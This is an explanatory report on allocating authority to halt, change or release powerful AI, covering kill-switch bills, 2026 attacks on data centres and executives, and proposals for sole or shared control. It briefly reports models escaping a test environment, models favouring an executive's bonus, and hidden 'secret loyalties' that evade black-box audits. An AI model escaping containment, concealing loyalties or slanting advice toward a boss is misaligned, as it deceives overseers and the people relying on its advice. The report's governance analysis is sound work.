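# One Authority or Many: Who Should Be Able to Halt, Change or Release Powerful AI When the Controllers Can Be Attacked

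## What it means to control an AI system, and to lose the controller

Controlling an AI system means having the power to stop it, alter it, and decide who may use it. The company that built the system usually holds all three powers, often through a handful of people. Someone who kills, dismisses, threatens or impersonates the right person can leave a powerful system with nobody in charge, or can take charge of it. Spreading the powers among more people reduces that risk, but it also adds people who might panic or take a bribe. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar problem for decades. It is newer for AI, but in 2026 Iranian drones damaged commercial data centres, and a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of one of the best-known AI executives.

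An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights are the strengths of the connections between simple units in a network, and developers adjust them by training the network on huge amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

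The largest models run on specialised chips in data centres. Most users reach them over the internet and never hold the weights, but some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. This matters for control because a stop command works only on copies running on machines that the person giving it can reach. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a company's accounts, so that it can carry out tasks as well as produce text. It can keep doing the wrong thing overnight, when its owners are not watching.

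### Three powers

Suppose a travel company's agent for booking hotel rooms starts booking every room twice. The duty manager stops it using halt authority, the recognised power to stop an AI system that is running or being trained. An engineer then rewrites the agent's instructions so that it checks for an existing booking first. This takes change authority, the recognised power to alter a system's weights, instructions or safeguards. Allowing the agent to resume booking takes release authority, which covers putting a system into use, widening access to it, and restarting it after a halt.

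Halting, changing and releasing a system are kept apart here because they differ in how easily anyone can undo them. The company can usually reverse a halt by restarting the agent, although it loses business in the meantime. It can reverse a change if it kept the old version. In the most extreme form of release, the developer publishes the weights, and no later halt order can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risks then spread across borders irreversibly and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily.

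Halting can also be done by degrees, and Casper and colleagues collect several designs for this. IBM's design first slows the agent's use of its tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and reserves a kill switch with no recovery for critical cases. Anthropic lets users redirect its coding agent mid-task without ending the task. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also want a rollback function, because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In the travel company example, the company would still have to cancel the duplicate bookings. Some of these designs put the stop control in system privileges outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot block its own shutdown.

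These definitions include the word "recognised" because the authority to control a system is different from the ability to control it. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) draw this distinction in *Pressing the Button*, a survey of how nuclear-armed states would order a launch. Authority is legal or political, and ability is physical. A technician with access to the power supply may be able to stop a model without having the right to, while the chief executive has the right but may not know which machines to turn off. An attacker can target either authority or ability.

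### Sole and devolved authority

Under sole authority, one person or body decides without needing anyone else's consent. Under devolved authority, several parties hold a power that is meant to survive the loss of one of them. Devolved authority can follow either of two opposite rules. Under a one-can-act rule, any holder may use the power alone. Under a quorum rule, a fixed minimum number of holders must agree before anyone can use it.

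A one-can-act rule makes it easier to act than sole authority does, and a quorum makes it harder. Suppose the travel company gives three managers the power to stop its agent, and two of them are asleep when the double bookings begin. Under a one-can-act rule, the third manager stops the agent at once. Under a quorum of two, the agent keeps running until a second manager can be reached. But if the agent is working properly and one manager misreads a report and panics, the one-can-act rule lets that manager shut it down, while the quorum gives a colleague the chance to refuse.

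In the same example, an attacker must put all three managers out of reach to disable the halt under the one-can-act rule, but can misuse it by corrupting any one of them. Under the quorum of two, removing two managers disables the halt, and corrupting two lets the attacker misuse it. Requiring all three managers to agree is a poor defence against removal, because losing any one blocks the other two. Advice to "share control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rule and which of the three powers the rule governs.

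### Decapitation, loss and capture

In military writing, decapitation means killing an enemy's commanders or cutting them off from their forces. The word needs a wider sense for AI, because most of the people in command are civilians at companies, who can be removed in many ways. An attacker can kill executives or wreck the data centre they depend on. Police can arrest them, or a board can dismiss them. A court or ministry can compel them to act against their own judgement, as with the government stop order of June 2026. A thief with stolen credentials can give orders in their name. They can also be unharmed but lose their connection to the machines, for example if submarine cables are cut. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 17 such cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa.

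Several of these are lawful, and some may be welcome. A board is supposed to dismiss a reckless chief executive, for example. "Decapitation" here means only that the person who held the power has lost it, whether or not that is a good thing.

An attack on the controller can leave control lost, meaning that nobody can command the system, or captured, meaning that the wrong party can. Writers on AI safety mostly use "loss of control" for a system that escapes human oversight, but losing the controller can leave a perfectly obedient system just as unsupervised. Killing the only holder of a password tends to produce loss, while stealing the password produces capture. Coercion also produces capture, which is hard to detect in this case because the orders come from the right person through the right channel.

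Loss and capture call for different precautions. After a loss, much depends on the default on silence, meaning whether, when no valid instruction arrives, the system stops, continues or takes some action its builders chose beforehand. This default doesn't help against capture, because the system is receiving instructions that look valid. Spare holders help against loss, but under a one-can-act rule they make capture easier.

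### Attacks in 2026 and the argument for sabotage

On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates went offline. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

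AWS builds its network so that other data centres take over when one fails, and the disruption looked limited at first. But the damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

It is unclear whether AI was the target. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the strike on the Bahrain site was deliberate, because the site might support enemy military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that American forces use AWS, among other things to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and there is no public evidence on whether the strikes affected any military computing. The attackers captured nothing, and Amazon's managers kept their authority but lost the machinery they exercised it on. In the terms set out above, a drone strike on a data centre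 is a crude halt by a party with no halt authority, and it leaves the owner unable to restart.

The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of sites across the country, sources told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are also considering air defences and underground construction. In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video that named the campus's first phase as a potential target and included a map purporting to show its location. Spreading the hardware across many sites makes it harder to destroy, but doesn't protect authority over the system if one office still gives all the orders.

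Attacks on people have been smaller and less organised. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set a gate alight. Within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters threatening to burn it down, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a list of names and addresses and a text that called for the killing of people who run or fund AI companies. He was charged with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and has pleaded not guilty. A few days after the attack, gunfire struck the same house (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026).

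That last detail comes from Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, which also describes threats against Anthropic. In April a man slipped into the lobby of its San Francisco office behind an employee and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed. Liferaft, a security intelligence firm, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May. That count is weak evidence of danger, because most online threats come to nothing and Liferaft has a commercial interest in the number. The spending on guards is weak evidence too, since Meta spends more than eight times as much on Mark Zuckerberg. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic also reported physical and digital attempts to obtain confidential information. These may matter more for the question of control, because someone who wants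 to become the controller, rather than remove one with a firebomb, needs secrets.

All of the people in these cases seem to have acted alone. Nearly a year before the Gulf strikes, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would attack one another's AI projects as a matter of policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their argument, a state close to building it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival will act before the project is finished.

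A rival state will also have plenty of ways to act. Hendrycks and colleagues list them in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Next is covert sabotage, in which planted or extorted insiders tamper with the weights or the training data, and hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Then come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, physical strikes on data centres (which they think are probably unnecessary), and finally wider hostilities. Defence is hard because nothing now protects a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground takes three to five times as long, pushes the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and does not stop insiders or hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state should attempt such a project, since none can expect to finish it undisturbed. They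 call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The lower rungs of this ladder are attacks on control as much as on hardware. An extorted insider who corrupts the weights has in effect taken the authority to change the system without anyone noticing. A quorum rule might stop that insider but would be useless against a missile. Any plan to make control survive attack also conflicts with the standoff, which depends on each side remaining vulnerable. For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. If a state buries its servers to protect a legitimate controller, its rivals may think it is preparing to win the race.

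In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the standoff exists by default. Such deterrence requires every serious contender to believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival will escalate, and that escalation will either work or end in total war. States have often failed to act on much clearer threats, and North Korea got its nuclear weapons by betting that others would not stop it. Mowshowitz also questions whether strikes on data centres could stay limited and what a few months of delay would accomplish. He adds that human saboteurs may achieve less as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking.

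These are good objections, and the events of 2026 answer only a small part of them. Iran showed that a state at war will attack commercial data centres, but it was retaliating in a war already under way, which is very different from starting one to interrupt a rival's training run. Still, designers of control arrangements can take the list of methods seriously without accepting the whole theory of deterrence, because extorted insiders and tampered weights are problems at any level of international tension.

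### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners face the same underlying difficulty, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais describe how states trade one requirement off against the other. To strengthen "never", nearly all of them require two people to act together at certain points in the chain of command. To strengthen "always", some pass launch authority to another official if the leader is incapacitated. For part of the Cold War, the United States also gave commanders advance permission to use the weapons, which is known as predelegation. The extreme case is a "dead hand" system that would launch even if the political leaders were dead.

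The counterpart for AI is a halt that always works when it is needed and never happens when it is not. Without the first property, a dangerous system may keep running because the one person who could stop it is dead, locked out or under duress. A frightened employee, an extortionist or a hostile government could also trigger a halt and turn off something that people rely on. The outages from the strikes in the Gulf, which reached banks, payment services and delivery apps, give some idea of the harm. If hospitals or power grids come to depend on AI agents, attackers can use a halt that is too easy to trigger as a weapon.

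The nuclear comparison has limits. A launch cannot be undone, so in that respect it is more like publishing a model's weights than switching a model off. "When needed" is also a harder standard than "when properly ordered", because someone has to judge what the system is doing, and a legitimate order to halt can still be a mistake. And unlike a missile, which stays in its silo if it receives no orders, an agent keeps working unless somebody built it to stop.

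## The case for one accountable authority

The simplest way to resolve the always/never dilemma is to put one person or body in charge and guard that party well. People who favour this for AI disagree about who it should be. Some want a government official, some would trust the company that built the model, and some want a single national or international project to replace the competing companies. Most of their proposals are not strictly sole authority, because they give someone else a veto.

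### Who would hold it

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed that July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let one cabinet officer, the secretary of homeland security, order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement. The secretary would have the final say on halting a system, though the company could still stop its own model without asking anyone.

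Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to have a say over release as well. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the most capable models to aircraft and proposes a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit the power to those four dangers and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such a regulator could refuse a release but not order one, so releasing a model would require the consent of both the company and the government.

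This is a stronger power than OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has proposed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, cannot block a deployment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The critics may be right about the motive, but the rules would also bind Anthropic, and they could be good whoever profits from them.

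Wang (2026) sets out the case for trusting the developer in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, but mostly argues against it. Wang calls the idea "frontier-provider sovereignty" and treats Amodei's essay as its clearest statement. That reading is odd, because Amodei asks for a government power to overrule developers and warns that neither companies nor governments can safely be fully entrusted with AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Wang also cites, fits the label better. Under that policy, the company sets its own danger thresholds, writes its own risk reports and has its own executives approve the decision, with outside review in some cases.

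Proposals for a single project go furthest, since they would merge the developers or take them over. The usual aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control, but only if they fail financially. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would nationalize them without waiting for financial failure, arguing that oligarchs should not own a weapon of mass destruction.

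### Speed in an emergency

An AI agent can do a lot of damage while a committee arranges to meet. If the harm grows by the hour, each extra person who has to agree adds to it, because the decision must wait for the slowest of them. One decision-maker with a clear legal power to act avoids that wait.

The government stop order of June 2026 shows how fast a single authority can act. At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Kill Switch Act would preserve that speed by requiring a company to obey an order while appealing it.

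A fast decision is only useful if it is right, and here the two sides disagreed about the facts. Officials thought someone had found a dangerous way around the safeguards on one of the models. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". A second official with a veto might have asked for better evidence, delaying the decision by some hours. Still, a mistaken halt can usually be reversed, so a hasty decision to stop a model is easier to accept than a hasty decision to release one.

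Detecting a problem may also take longer than deciding to stop it. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Rep. Ted Lieu's congressional website. Even an official with the power to stop them immediately would first have had to know about them.

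The need for speed is a good argument against requiring a quorum to halt, because getting several people to agree takes time, but it gives no reason to prefer one holder to several who can act independently. Under a one-can-act rule, three officials are as fast as one, and losing one of them does not disable the halt. A defender of sole authority therefore also has to argue that the other two officials would cause too many mistaken halts.

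Amodei also complains that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while in four years AI models went from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is a reason to create the power before an emergency, whoever gets it.

### One address for responsibility

When several people share a power, each can blame the others for misusing it or failing to use it. With one holder, everyone knows whom to question, sue or dismiss. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act make a similar argument about legal authority. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Anthropic's models. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" instead. The bill would also require an officer who acted under it to explain each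 order to Congress.

The same idea can apply inside a company. The *Advanced AI Framework*, the legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay, would require each large developer to name the executive primarily accountable for its safety plan. The developer would have to certify every year that it had followed the plan, and would face civil penalties for materially misrepresenting its compliance.

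Wang argues for limiting the developer's authority because the organization using the AI is responsible for the results. Suppose a bank's AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The developer knows the model best, but it doesn't know whether the bank has approved that firm or what its contracts allow. If the transfer goes wrong, the bank has to answer to its regulator and its customers. A developer that controlled such decisions would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers had the reverse problem of being accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

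Wang therefore divides the decisions. The developer, or some other authority at that level, decides whether to release a model, scale it up or connect it to dangerous tools. The organisation using the model decides whether a particular action goes ahead. Where both kinds of risk are serious, Wang wants control at both levels, but does not settle whose decision stands if they disagree. The evidence for this scheme is thin. Wang compares public guidelines and market surveys, and the scores that favour the scheme are Wang's own judgements. Wang also acknowledges a possible bias towards a system for approving and recording agents' actions that Wang had proposed earlier. But the basic division is sensible because it gives each decision to the party with the relevant information, and it leaves the developer with much less than sole authority.

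Naming a responsible person achieves little unless someone else can judge what that person did. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the secretary who issued an order to reconsider it, or ask a federal court to review it. A developer in charge of its own releases judges its own product and earns money if it approves it. Anthropic concedes that "self-assessment is not enough" and would require a review by an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer.

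Anthropic also suggests several ways legislators could restrain the government agency. They could require it to sue and let a court impose the remedy. They could allow it to act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of serious danger, and not on its own opinion of the risk. They could also require it to hold all equally capable models to the same standard, which is the main protection against favouritism. These checks are reasonable, but the first two add parties whose cooperation the agency needs. With both in place, an evaluator might have to find the danger, the agency bring the case and a judge agree, which is close to a quorum of three.

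For imminent catastrophes, the framework suggests a compromise in which the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This looks like the best version of a single halting authority, because a captured or mistaken official could do only temporary damage. It would work poorly for releases, since no court can recall published weights.

However, American courts and elections don't make the secretary answerable to users abroad, such as a hospital in another country. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments are increasingly wary of Washington's apparent control over models that people use around the world. It also cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

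### Fewer parties who can release by mistake

If ten companies can each release a dangerous model, the least cautious one decides for everyone, because it can publish the weights even if the other nine rightly hold back. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. With a single gatekeeper, release no longer depends on the most optimistic company's judgement.

The best argument for making the developer that gatekeeper is that it sees the danger first. Wang grants that a developer may notice a jump in a model's abilities, or signs that it could help with biological or cyber attacks, before any customer could, and accepts an emergency veto for developers on these grounds. But a company under commercial pressure may explain the warning signs away instead of acting on them. Outsiders are also getting less of the information they would need to check. Wang cites an index of developers' transparency,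 on which the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025.

If the worry is that too few people have to approve a release, the same argument favours requiring two approvals over one. With a sole authority, a single mistake, bribe or impersonation is enough to cause a bad release. Amodei's scheme, in which the company and the government can each refuse, protects against a mistaken release better than either would alone, provided that they don't simply copy each other's judgement.

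A gatekeeper also cannot control releases outside its reach. Rep. Ted Lieu said the Kill Switch Act as written would not cover open-weight models, in an interview reproduced in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

Models can also get out through theft, and one argument for a single project is that it would have fewer places to guard. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. One project could have government-grade security and a larger budget for it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that the weights would probably be harder to steal. But a single project would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious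 attacks. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought cannot say which effect would be stronger, and it is hard to see how anyone could at present.

### A halt across rival firms

Suppose every leading developer privately thinks that the whole industry should stop for three months. A company that stops alone loses customers and perhaps its technical lead, so each waits for the others. Even if they all promise to stop, none can inspect the others' data centres to check. Somebody has to order all of them to stop at the same time and then verify that they have.

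This is the best of the four arguments for a central authority, because individual firms cannot solve the problem by being more careful. Some of the people who would have to stop work seem to agree. In August 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies called on the federal government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Kill Switch Act would provide part of what they asked for, since the government would verify compliance by audit or inspection. But its orders would go to the company whose system was involved in an incident, so halting the whole industry would require a broader power.

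A single authority would also need to reach other countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively recommends a single project run by a coalition of democracies and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up to own a global satellite network. Member countries would agree to ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project. With no close competitor, the project could slow down at dangerous moments, and the paper suggests that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

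The monopoly that makes this pause possible is also the main objection to a single project. Anyone who captured the project would face no rival of similar strength, which is why critics worry about coups carried out with AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen it as one. A pause is also not guaranteed. In an earlier note on a single Western project, Forethought warned that China might respond by speeding up, and that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop. Forethought also doubted that such a powerful project would keep respecting its own checks and balances. Its best guess, though very uncertain, was that centralising would do more harm than good.

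The later plan is meant to address this by dividing control inside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty has nine founders, so at least six would have to agree, including the United States, because the other members together hold less than two-thirds of the votes. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders.

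The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If each leader could use them alone, as the plan seems to intend, any one of them could halt the AI, but changing or releasing it would require a quorum. The switches are mainly for use if the United States tries to seize the data centres after the project has built AGI.

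## The case for spreading authority

Guards and secure buildings protect a sole authority from outsiders, but they don't help if the person in charge means harm. The most detailed argument for spreading control over AI, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), is based on that worry. Others favour spreading control because an attacker can remove a single controller, or because no single overseer can stop everything that matters.

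### Coups that need very few people

A coup today needs human help, though often not much. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. They seize a radio station and a few buildings, then announce that the generals support them. Soldiers who dislike the new rulers still don't want to be the only ones resisting. In 1967, 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin. But plotters in an established democracy rarely find even that many. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

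Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove the need for such helpers. The most direct route is what they call singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first when they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that soldiers would have refused. Heads of state have an interest in such systems and a legitimate claim to command the army, so the arrangement could look normal until somebody abused it. Davidson told AXRP that a loyal tenth of the forces could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, in which case a seemingly cautious default of inaction would help the plotters.

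Some evidence suggests that current models favour whoever they report to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight leading models to recommend investments for a fictional company. The projects cost money immediately and paid off later, while the chief executive's bonus depended on reaching an income target. Across 5,757 trials, the models tended to make recommendations that protected the bonus. Favouring a boss's bonus is much less serious than helping a boss seize a country, but the bias seems to have come from the reporting relationship, without anyone building it in.

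An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could order them to hide such a loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass it to the next, until an army bought a model that had it. No human engineer would have to take part, and outsiders might not notice. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model failed to find it.

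*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similar failure. It defines a secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour a particular actor, which appears only under a private activation condition. Davidson and colleagues fear something more complex, a system that flexibly pursues its hidden master's interests in any situation. The paper's result is a good reason to give auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

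The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack military systems, or to design weapons without employing staff who might alert the public. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow because the cost of training keeps rising and because executives can demand unmonitored use of their own models. A company that automates its research might also pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would produce as much progress, from software alone, as three recent years did. This is one researcher's forecast, and the danger would be smaller if rivals could catch up quickly.

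All of this assumes AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely heavily on AI, which they have started to do. Forethought mentions reports that Claude assisted with targeting during the American military engagement with Iran, although that is still very different from replacing soldiers.

### What they would share out

Davidson and colleagues want to divide decisions first. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officials or need approval from more than one, and perhaps a judge could veto them. Contracts would let a company and a government each block an especially dangerous project or deployment. Inside a developer, separate teams would write the model's rules, prepare the training data and run the training, and several people would review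 the code. In this report's terms, these are mostly quorum rules for changing and releasing AI.

They also want to share access to the strongest models with auditors, legislators and ordinary employees, so that no faction has a monopoly. How widely each capability is shared would depend on what it can do. Most people could safely have AI that gives strategic advice. Hacking tools would go first to those who defend critical systems, and weapons design would stay restricted and be overseen by several government bodies.

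Armies would buy from several suppliers, so that one compromised developer could not control everything. This works only if the suppliers are independent. Three contractors that used the same company's AI to build their products could all pass on the same hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single national project unless other risks made it necessary, though they accept that it might reduce racing and better protect model weights. If a government went ahead, they would want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models. Forethought wants someone to draft such a plan now, because a government would probably create the project in a crisis and use whatever template was available.

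A leader strong enough to stage a coup may also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues reply that some safeguards, such as contract terms, cannot be changed without another party's agreement. They also think many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is plausible for an opportunistic executive but less so for a president with emergency powers. US rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive, which Forethought points out could disappear at any time.

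### Surviving an attack

The argument from survival holds even if no leader is wicked. If several people can each order a halt, the others can still order one after any one of them is lost, as with the travel company's three managers. Spreading authority also reduces the reward for attacking anyone, because an attacker gains little by killing one person.

Davidson and colleagues make a similar but narrower argument. They call a centralised project a "single point of failure" because the government would depend on one supplier, whose flaws would appear in every system at once. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more broadly that too much centralisation creates brittle single points of failure, but that too much distribution can start a race to the bottom.

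Adding more holders of authority helps only if one attack cannot remove them all. Five officials who work in the same building, or log in through the same company's servers, are in practice one target. The AI industry is similarly concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure at one of them could affect many companies at once.

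Giving a sole controller a deputy works well if the controller dies and everyone knows it, but badly if someone is threatening the controller or giving orders with a stolen password, because the deputy sees no reason to take over. When communications fail, the deputy may also lose time finding out whether the controller is dead or just unreachable. Someone who already shares the power to halt the AI can use it without settling that question first.

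The need for authority to survive an attack is a good reason to let each of several people halt a system, but a much weaker reason to let each of them change or release it. If an attack removes everyone who can order a halt, a dangerous system keeps running, whereas losing everyone who can approve a release leaves a new model unused, which is usually tolerable. Changing a system falls in between. A model may need urgent repair when its engineers are out of reach, but if five people can each alter the weights alone, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

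### More people who can refuse

In September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody is in a position to refuse, and look for people who could be. Several groups can act without permission from one another. A parliament can attach conditions to a defence budget. Investors can withhold money, and cloud providers computing power. A hospital can decline to buy from a developer that won't name the person able to stop its system.

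Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A named person has to answer for each decision to go ahead. They would first ask laboratories to publish who holds which power. Later, a contract would put an independent supervisor, paid from a common fund, inside each laboratory. That supervisor could block very large training runs, the release of models above a set level of ability, and agents operating outside a test environment.

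Most of these levers work slowly. Selling shares, for example, does not stop an agent that is already deleting files. The levers restrain development and release, but halting the AI still depends on the supervisor or on the staff of the organisation using it. A contract also binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They think legislation will have to follow.

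Their evidence is fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, which they call "principles, not proof". In one cautionary case, the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

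In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) focuses more on systems that are already running. An agent may run on one company's servers, use a model on another's and act through the tools of a third. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, would require every party that controls part of a deployment to keep a working means of stopping it, and to stop it when ordered. These parties would have to agree on a plan beforehand. In an emergency, a public agency could order cloud providers and companies that host models to interrupt a particular activity. Each order would include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would lapse after a short period unless renewed.

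This spreads the ability to stop an AI system much more widely than the authority to do so, since a single agency could still give the order. Perez makes an exception for agents that control physical equipment, where the provider would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. This is a one-can-act rule that gives the authority to the general public.

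Proposals for "spreading authority" have quite different effects. Davidson and colleagues mostly want a leader to need more people's consent before commanding AI forces or altering a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want more people to be able to refuse on their own. For a release, these are equivalent, because if any of five people can refuse, all five have to consent. For a halt, they are opposites, because requiring everyone's consent to a halt is a quorum rule, while letting anyone refuse to continue is a one-can-act rule. Perez's proposal mainly adds parties who must obey an order. Sharing access to strong AI gives more people the power to act without giving any of them a veto over the rest.

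### The costs of having many holders

When everyone can act, each person may leave it to someone else. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Such cases seem to be unusual, and Perez also cites a study of public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten. But a company that gives fifty employees the power to stop an agent should still make one of them responsible for watching it. Naming the person who approved a release doesn't solve this problem, because here nobody made a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, which would partly address it.

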